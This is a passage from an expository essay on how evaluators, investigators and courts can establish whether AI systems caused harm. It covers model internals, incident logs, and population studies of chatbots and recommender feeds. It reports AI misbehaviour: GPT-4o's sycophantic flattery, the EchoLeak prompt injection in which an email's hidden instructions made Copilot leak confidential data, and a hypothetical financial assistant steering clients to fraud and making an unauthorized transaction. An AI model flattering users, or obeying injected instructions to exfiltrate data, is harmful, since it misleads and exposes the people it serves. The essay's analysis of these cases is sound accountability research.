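Evaluators can do some of this work with much less than full access. Token probabilities can reveal a bias before it changes any decision. Suppose the loan model gives "approve" a probability of 97 percent for the man and 80 percent for the woman. A product that always chooses the more likely word approves both, so a black-box test shows no difference.

Probabilities also help evaluators measure rare failures. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of naming bromide at a certain point in a recorded conversation, an evaluator can read that number from a single run. With outputs alone, the evaluator would need hundreds of thousands of runs to estimate it. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's successive words gives the probability of the whole sentence. But the same advice can be worded in many ways, so the total chance of receiving it is still hard to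 calculate.

Token probabilities don't show why the model prefers one word over another. If the company also lets the evaluator read activations from some layers, the evaluator can use probes on those layers. Patching requires inserting activations as well as reading them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe grey-box access as a range. They place gradient attribution in the middle, while comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning requires access at the more permissive end. To run all of these experiments on any layer, an evaluator needs at least de facto white-box access.

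### How reliable the methods are

Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, the set of components that together produce some behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from one input to another, and that small changes to the data or the settings produced very different circuits. Two evaluators might therefore blame different parts of the same model without either making a mistake.

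Newer methods fix some of this. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit will stay stable when researchers swap in equivalent examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that substantially reduces the variation between batches of similar prompts. It also reports that rephrased prompts tend to activate different circuits. Better statistics may not solve this problem, because there may be no single mechanism to find.

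Another limit is computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls patching and ablation the gold standard for locating behaviour but notes that they need a lot of it. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), exact tests need a separate run for each component. Attribution patching is a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. It fails in several known ways, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a correction. An evaluator can use the shortcut to choose promising components and then run full patching on those.

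*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that patching a selected part of an activation can create the illusion of having found the cause, for example by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the assumption that they have found every pathway. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest a stronger conclusion than the evidence supported. A typical example was calling something "the" circuit for a behaviour after showing only that changing it had an effect.

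These problems matter less to someone investigating one recorded decision. The evaluator of the woman's loan application only needs to show that the swap reverses this denial, that it still does so when the application is reworded, and that swapping activations between two men's applications has no such effect. That finding would be narrow but fairly solid. Extending it to other applicants would require testing many more pairs, and the unstable circuits would then be a serious obstacle.

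### From the model's answer to the harm

Even a perfect account of the denial would not establish that the model harmed the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) criticizes published papers for reading attribution scores as causal effects, and says the methods "do not compute causal effects on the world". Patching does measure a causal effect, but only on the model's output. It cannot show whether the loan officer followed the recommendation or whether another bank would have lent the money.

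Cen and colleagues describe how State Farm, sued over its treatment of Black homeowners' insurance claims, argued that employees decided claims individually even though it used automated tools. An expert could not refute that with full access to the tools' weights alone, and would also need records of what employees saw and did.

I think the objection limits what a model's internals can prove, but they are no less useful for the question they do address. If other evidence shows that the bank followed the model, a patching result can help establish whether the applicant's sex affected the denial and which part of the model was involved.

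### Persuading a court

US federal judges admit expert testimony only if they find that it rests on reliable principles and methods. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), a law firm's note on experts who use AI, warns that courts may exclude an opinion if the expert doesn't understand how the tool reached its output. An expert who relies on a second AI system to label what the activations of the system being assessed mean could face this objection. The other side could also easily point out that circuits change when someone rewords the prompts.

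A simple patching experiment is easier to defend. The expert can say that the application stayed the same, one component's response changed, and the denial became an approval. Judges can also now get background from the guide to AI in the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025).

There is some precedent for evidence from inside a program influencing a judge. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Cen and colleagues explain that the defence had pointed to an audit of a similar program, FST. FST's code contained an undocumented design choice that later turned out to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. An expert can show a court the relevant lines of source code, but a model's weights contain no readable rule about women or loans. The court would have to rely on the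 experiment, and the opposing expert would need the same access to repeat it.

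## The case for records of how the system was built and used

To rerun the woman's loan decision, an evaluator needs her application exactly as the model received it. If the bank's software had added a credit report to the prompt and kept no copy, even an evaluator with all the model's weights would be testing the wrong input, and might blame the model for a denial caused by an error in the report.

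Some researchers want investigators to start with outside-the-box records, such as change logs, system prompts, retrieved text, tool calls and training documents. They argue that many causes lie outside the weights, and that faults in the weights come from training, which leaves its own records.

xAI's chatbot Grok is a simple example. In May 2025 it began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a company statement that traced this to a change in the system prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The weights would not have revealed this, because the system prompt is not in them. An outside tester could have noticed only that something had changed. Someone with both versions of the prompt could check the company's explanation by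 running the same model with each.

### Which record tests which cause

Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own, for instance by browsing the web or making purchases. They borrowed the approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back through supervision to the organization's practices. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

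- **System factors** are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. A coding assistant that adds subscription payments to a website might, for example, leave out the code that bills customers every month. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

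One incident can involve all three. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. The page is a contextual factor, the scaffolding's failure to filter it is a system factor, and the agent's failure to tell the page's instructions from the user's is a cognitive error. If correcting any one of these would have prevented the harm, each is a but-for cause.

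The table condenses the paper's list of which records help to identify which kind of cause.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | yes | no | no |
| User's prompts and retrieved material | no | yes | no |
| Scaffolding logs | yes | no | no |
| System documentation and change logs | yes | no | no |
| Information about tools | no | yes | no |
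| Model's written reasoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Model's responses and actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Timestamps and identifiers | yes | yes | yes |

Some of the entries marked "no" are too strict. An investigator can hardly tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading the request. The model's written reasoning can help identify all three kinds of cause, but Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match the computation behind the action.

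They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct an incident, which requires the exact model version and its settings. If the harm is severe enough, they would add grey-box or white-box access. They would start with records, but they do not claim that records make access to the model unnecessary.

### GPT-4o's flattery and the EchoLeak flaw

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One new reward signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what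 it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Investigators can learn from a change log which changes to test, but not which of them mattered. To find that out, someone would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes. Three changes give eight combinations, including all three and none, and OpenAI had made more than three. An outsider would need the earlier model, the training data and a lot of computing power to run this experiment.

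OpenAI's internal test results could help a court decide whether the company should have held the update back, but they do not explain why the model flattered people. The standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The release process included no specific test for flattery.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had let the email in and the data out, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised that they weren't and followed them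 anyway. These faults may need different repairs. To find out which one occurred, investigators would want logs of the attack, the model's written reasoning, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. Without these records, outsiders also cannot judge whether Microsoft removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

Public incident databases have the same problem, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. One attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller information could reveal a more precise cause, such as the instructions a company gave the people who rated a model's answers.

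### One fraud, three conclusions

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the financial assistant, the three investigators differ in both what they find and how confident they can be. The assistant steers clients toward the fraudulent product for several weeks, then makes an unauthorized transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in its retrieval store, a prompt injection, a model update, or weak controls on its payment tool.

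| Investigator | Main evidence | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | High |
| Financial firm | Prompts, client histories, stored documents, tool records, logs of policy checks | The suspicious document does not reproduce the steering alone, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
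| Regulator | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The assistant steered clients systematically, but the cause could be the model or its inputs | Low |

The regulator does not have the model, so it has to experiment on a surrogate built to imitate the original. This makes the regulator less confident in its results. The provider has also since updated the original, which lowers the regulator's confidence further.

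The firm's finding rules out less than it seems to. A document that does not cause the steering by itself might still be necessary for it, if the poisoned model misbehaves only when it reads that document. To check, the firm would also have to replay the conversations with the document removed. If the policy checks ran as configured but an unauthorized transaction still went through, someone should examine the configuration.

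The provider's conclusion also calls for caution. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the methods for linking behaviour to training data as indicators of a cause, and say they are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. In the story, the provider finds the fault in its own training data. If it had blamed the firm's documents instead, it would have had an obvious interest in doing so, and the firm could not have examined the model to check.

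The confidence levels are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own judgements about a fictional case. They say their framework has not yet been evaluated across real investigations, and they offer it as a starting point.

### What disappears first

Investigators of computer crime try to collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want AI investigators to do the same, following their nine-level ranking of evidence by how fast it decays.

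| Evidence | What an investigator depends on |
|---|---|
| Activations in the processor's memory | Recording equipment set up before the incident |
| Full text given to the model | Someone having saved it at the time |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Someone having captured them at the time |
| Running state of the surrounding software | A memory copy, which current tools interpret poorly |
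| Logs | Someone having switched logging on |
| Documents the system retrieves from | A copy made before the documents change |
| Agent's stored memory and records of its actions | Software that keeps them |
| Weights and saved training stages | Access to the party that holds them |
| Training data and its history | Access to the original developer |

The provider usually keeps the most durable evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to reach.

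That fits their fraud case, where the cause is in the training data. In Grok's case, the most useful evidence was a short piece of text and a record of when it changed. A company can keep and disclose both with little effort. Users still had to rely on xAI to explain what had happened.

### Proving which version was running

Even a perfect copy of a conversation is of limited use if nobody knows which system produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings, retrieved material and surrounding software that produced it.

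An update to GPT-4o shows how quickly this can matter. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. A reply that a user received that weekend and later complained about could have come from the new model with either the old or the new prompt. By Wednesday, an evaluator who typed the same question into ChatGPT would have been testing a different model. The physicians in the bromide case had a similar problem.

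A company could attach a signed record to every reply, including hashes of the model's weights and system prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator could later compute the hash of the model the company supplies and check that it matches the one in the record. But the company could sign a false record, so someone independent would have to check that the hashes belonged to the system actually running.

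### Records that nobody kept

Logs contain what people tell a chatbot about their health, money and families. Removing names does not fully protect their privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that its holders had tried to anonymize. Storing logs also costs money, especially for agents, whose logs may include every web page they read and every response from a tool.

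Companies delete logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the companies stored no inputs or outputs by default unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation needs more time. They also propose keeping logs longer where agents handle purchases or financial decisions, and restricting who can get a zero-retention agreement.

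This works only if someone notices the harm in time. The bromide patient had been taking sodium bromide for three months when he reached the hospital. If the company had deleted conversations after 30 days, his would probably have been gone before any doctor suspected a chatbot. Automated monitoring may not detect harm sooner. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

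Copies sometimes survive elsewhere. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, lists the user's own device and hosting companies' usage and billing records as possible sources. A billing record may show that someone used a model at a certain time, but it may not contain the conversation.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act will require some record-keeping for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarize it, these systems must automatically record events in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. The Act also covers how long companies must keep the logs and what technical documentation they need. It does not define anything like model-version attestation.

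These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety rules.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other cases. The July regulation did not postpone the Act's reporting article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

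The reporting duty has probably had little effect so far. The rules that define a high-risk system are among those the EU postponed. Most systems that reach the market before the new dates will come under the high-risk regime only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written after the July regulation came out, noted that the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on these reports. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents.

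A first report may contain little about the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definitive answer to a final report. Investigators may get more from the July regulation, which lets the Commission's AI Office order the companies it supervises to give access to their systems and retain data. The office can also appoint outside experts to help. But an order to retain data cannot recover a log the company has already deleted. A general chatbot answering a question about salt is probably not a high-risk system, so the logging duty might not have helped the bromide patient's doctors even if it had been in force.

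### From sequence to cause

Even a complete log may not show what caused a harm. Suppose it shows that an assistant read an email containing hidden instructions and, a minute later, sent a confidential file to a stranger. The email is an obvious possible cause, but a software fault might have sent the file anyway. To test this, an evaluator has to replay the situation many times with and without the email. If the assistant sends the file in 30 of 100 runs with the email and in none of 100 without it, the email very probably contributed. The evaluator needs the log to set up this experiment and must also be able to run the same version of the assistant that was involved.

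Staeves and colleagues reviewed which questions of this kind forensic methods can already answer. They concluded that investigators who have lawful access can collect the traces with existing techniques, or adapted versions of them. Analysing the traces is harder:

| Question | State of the methods |
|---|---|
| When did the abnormal behaviour begin? | Established |
| Where did the training data come from? | Established |
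| Did someone swap the model during deployment? | Established |
| What actions did the AI take? | Established |
| Did someone alter the training data? | Mostly need adapting |
| How did the data affect the model? | New methods needed |
| Which user input led to the AI's action? | New methods needed |

The questions about causes are the ones that need new methods. The provider's high confidence in the fraud case therefore looks optimistic, since it depends on tracing a behaviour to particular training examples. According to Staeves and colleagues, methods for explaining a model's outputs exist, but nobody has evaluated their forensic value, and the results are hard to defend in court because their uncertainty is unquantified.

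They advise starting with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and turning to the model only as a last resort. This seems to contradict Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who would collect the most short-lived evidence first. An investigator can follow both by securing the logs before anyone deletes them, then reading the documents before analysing the model.

Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on one real case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car hit a pedestrian. Of the 30 AI-related items they found in the public files, 26 were policies, documentation, audits or monitoring records, covering matters such as how Uber trained its safety drivers and how long they could drive. The other four were sensor data and the software's outputs, which investigators could use to establish when the car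 had identified the pedestrian and how it had reacted.

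## The case for data on the people affected

Investigators of the Uber crash already knew that the pedestrian had been harmed, and when. But many of the harms that people blame on chatbots and social media feeds, such as loneliness, depression and political hostility, develop over weeks or months and mostly away from the screen. A company's logs may show that a user stopped writing to a chatbot in March, but not whether she had died, recovered or switched to a rival product.

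Many social scientists and epidemiologists think evaluators should start with data about people. They want to know who used a system and how much, what happened to those users, and what happened to comparable people who did not use it. Even full access to the system's weights and logs would not give an evaluator that comparison group.

### Lonely people and companion chatbots

*Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 3,300 people by researchers in Hamburg. People who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were often lonelier and more isolated than people who did not. Chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots.

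The second possibility can produce a large false effect. Suppose a companion chatbot has no influence on anyone's mood. In a town of 10,000 people, 2,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use the chatbot, as do 400 of the other 8,000. Over the next year, 20 percent of the lonely people and 5 percent of the others become depressed, whether or not they use the chatbot.

| | Users | Users who become depressed | Non-users | Non-users who become depressed |
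|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Not lonely | 400 | 20 (5%) | 7,600 | 380 (5%) |
| Everyone | 1,400 | 220 (15.7%) | 8,600 | 580 (6.7%) |

Users of the chatbot are 2.3 times as likely as non-users to become depressed. The probability-of-causation formula would therefore give a 57 percent chance that the chatbot caused a particular user's depression, even though it harmed nobody.

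Loneliness is a confounder here because it both drives people to chatbots and makes them depressed, so chatbot use can appear to cause depression even when it doesn't. Researchers can remove this false effect by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, but only if someone measured loneliness before the chatbot use began. The same is true of bereavement, unemployment and any other confounder.

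Following people over time helps somewhat. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study in which loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use to more loneliness. A single survey could not have separated these two effects. Long studies lose participants, though. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, but when it tried to reach them again about a year later, only 439 answered. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing 63 percent, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. All the participants were users at the start, so the study had no group that had never used the service.

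The usual remedy is to let chance decide who is exposed. If a coin toss determines who uses the chatbot, the lonely people end up spread about evenly between the groups, and so do the bereaved and the unemployed, even if nobody measures any of this. Where researchers cannot randomize people, they can sometimes build the comparison in another way. None of the usual designs requires a model's weights:

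| Design | Where the comparison comes from | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Company holdout | The company withholds a feature from a random group of users | The company's data and cooperation |
| Supplied exposure | Researchers assign volunteers to use a chatbot, or a version they have modified | Volunteers and an ordinary account or API |
| Browser extension | Software on volunteers' computers reorders what a site sends them | Volunteers and a site that the software can read and rearrange |
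| Counterfactual bots | Automated accounts build up the same history, then follow different rules | Accounts and browsing records from real people |
| Data donation | Donors differ from one another, or supply two versions of their own feed | Volunteers and a way to copy their records |

### Assigning people to use a chatbot

Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran one of the largest such trials, with 12,365 French adults (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026). They asked half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. At the end, the first group was lonelier and less satisfied with life than the second, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Yet the first group rated the conversations as pleasant, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), so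 asking users whether they enjoy a chatbot would not have revealed the problem.

This is good evidence that the assignment made people lonelier, but it doesn't show which part of the assignment was responsible. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations might prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registration, specifies that the researchers never see the conversations, so the team cannot check this. Participants also chose their own tools, so the result does not implicate any particular company. Thinking about one's personal life every day might make people lonelier even without AI.

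A smaller Canadian trial had a comparison group for that last possibility. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen peer, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but there was no sign that it did worse.

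Other trials have found no effect or a benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with the companion chatbot Replika to three weeks of word games and found no significant difference in social health. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over the semester among students who used an AI program designed to improve wellbeing than it did in the control group. These findings are compatible with the French one, since the products, users and alternatives all differed, but they are a reason to distrust any general claim that "chatbots cause loneliness".

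A randomized trial can also contain a comparison that the researchers did not randomize. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine versions of a daily task with ChatGPT. Each version combined text or one of two voices with personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the team could analyse more than 300,000 messages. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants had explicitly consented to this analysis and received $100 each.

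The first version of the study reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because adjusting for something the treatment affects can create or hide differences, and the assigned condition partly determined how long people used the chatbot. People with the more expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

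In both versions, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But participants chose how much to use it, with averages ranging from one minute a day to nearly 28, so this finding has the same weakness as the Hamburg survey. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

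### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers can also create the exposure themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third used the unmodified version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

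Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Laboratory results may not show how much harm an AI system causes in ordinary use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of nearly 20,000 conversations, found that AI models shifted views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). In such studies, researchers assign people to conversations about the issue. Outside a study, a user can change the subject or never raise it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

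The study's own result is also limited. It concerns one economic policy and measures the effect of having the modified chatbot available. That effect may be small because people seldom discussed the policy rather than because the arguments were weak. An evaluator could not assume that a companion chatbot would have equally little influence on a teenager who talks with it for hours a day about one subject.

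Researchers need people's consent to expose them in this way, and asking for consent changes who takes part and perhaps how they behave. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with members of a Reddit forum without their knowledge or consent, and the backlash was severe. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which examines the accounts' persuasive tactics, describes the study as a discontinued field experiment.

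### Twitter's holdout group

Feeds and recommendation systems pose a different problem because nearly everyone on a platform is exposed to them. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. That person might well have searched for a hat anyway, so treating every click as a visit caused by the recommendation could overstate its effect.

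A company can solve this by withholding the system from some users at random. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left 1 percent of its users worldwide with a feed in reverse chronological order. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to find out whether ranking favoured some politicians. They collected posts from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020 and calculated

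amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the posts / share of chronological users who saw them) − 1

For Canada's Conservatives, amplification was 167 percent, meaning that the party's posts reached 2.67 times as large a share of users with ranked feeds as of users without them. For the Liberals, it was 43 percent. In Britain, it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. The main right-wing party gained more than its left-wing counterpart in six of the seven countries. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to a common fear.

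The pattern did not hold for individual politicians, whose amplification had no significant association with their party. Both results can hold because a party's total reach counts each user once. If one party's politicians reach different people and another's reach the same people, the first party's total grows more, even if ranking boosts every politician equally.

Despite random assignment, users with chronological feeds still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had found and shared, so the ranking system partly influenced them too. Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect for this reason. Twitter had also been using differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing.

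The study measured what people saw. To learn whether this changed their opinions or harmed anyone, Twitter would have had to survey both groups. The study was also not an external evaluation, since its lead authors worked at Twitter and another author was a paid consultant to the company. Outsiders rarely get such data except on a company's terms, as when Meta let academics run experiments during the 2020 US election.

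### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, experimented on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

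The researchers ran two experiments during the 2024 US election campaign, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people completed them. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Everyone's feed took about three seconds longer to load, so the delay could not explain a difference between groups. Seventy-four percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

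Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so either effect could be close to zero. But two results in opposite directions are more convincing than one, and surveys in the feed gave similar figures. Those surveys also showed changes in anger and sadness, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

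The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people's feelings, but not that X's ranking makes people more hostile than some other ranking would, because the researchers compared X's normal feed with their own altered versions of it. They also had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they had to take the posts they added from other participants' feeds. Participants had to use X in a desktop browser, so the study did not cover the phone app.

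### Bots with a real person's history

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) examines whether YouTube leads people to partisan videos or people find them on their own. Browsing records show what someone watched but not what YouTube recommended. Bots that click on every recommendation capture that missing information, but they can't show what a person would have watched otherwise. The researchers combined bots with 15 months of desktop browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans.

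1. They chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right news.
2. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos. The others followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top recommendation in the sidebar.
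4. The researchers compared how partisan the videos were.

Across 1,304 runs, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the bots that copied real people. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right recommendations had practically disappeared from the sidebar, though a few remained on the homepage.

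Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap to the viewer's own preference and conclude that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence. That seems too strong, because the real people also saw recommendations when they chose their videos, so their histories already include whatever influence YouTube had on them. The experiment compares following recommendations blindly with using YouTube as these people did. Measuring what they would have watched without recommendations would require a holdout like Twitter's. The researchers also point out that their results apply only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, since nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier version.

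Bots can simulate a viewer's clicks, but researchers need real users to measure opinions and moods. Those users can also donate their own records. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the ranked and chronological versions of participants' own Twitter timelines and asked them about the posts, which gave outsiders something close to Twitter's internal comparison. Ranking raised Elon Musk's visibility far more than that of any other account.

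Fréget and colleagues could likewise have used donated conversations to find out whether the chatbots encouraged rumination. But donors choose to take part, and they may leave out the conversations that embarrass them most. If the user has died, researchers depend on relatives who can get into the account.

### What public records showed about COMPAS

Sometimes public records already contain the outcomes. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept the formula secret. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who faced new charges over the next two years.

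Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that the ratings predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants did reoffend.

Both sides were right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 why such figures conflict:

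FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders with a high rating, p the share of the group that reoffends, PPV the share of highly rated people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders with a low rating. In ProPublica's data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. If p differs between two groups and PPV is the same for both, then FPR, FNR or both must differ, whatever formula produced the ratings. The unequal error rates mattered to the people affected, but they were not evidence that COMPAS treated otherwise identical defendants differently because of race.

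ProPublica also reported that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal record. In 2020 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues argued that this analysis made a wrong assumption about how COMPAS used age. With a different assumption, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. Neither side could settle the matter from public records, which lacked the answers to a long questionnaire that COMPAS also used. An evaluator who could submit questionnaires and see the scores could have measured how much each answer affected them.

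Public data allowed outsiders to correct mistakes. Matias Barenstein, an economist, found in 2019 that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the calculated two-year reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 percent. The mistake had little effect on the error rates in ProPublica's headline finding.

Even with the formula, an evaluator could not have said how many people COMPAS kept in jail. That number depends on what judges would have decided without the score, so the evaluator would have to compare defendants whose judges saw the score with similar defendants whose judges did not. New charges are an imperfect measure of crime, since they depend partly on whom the police arrest.

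### Harms too rare for a trial

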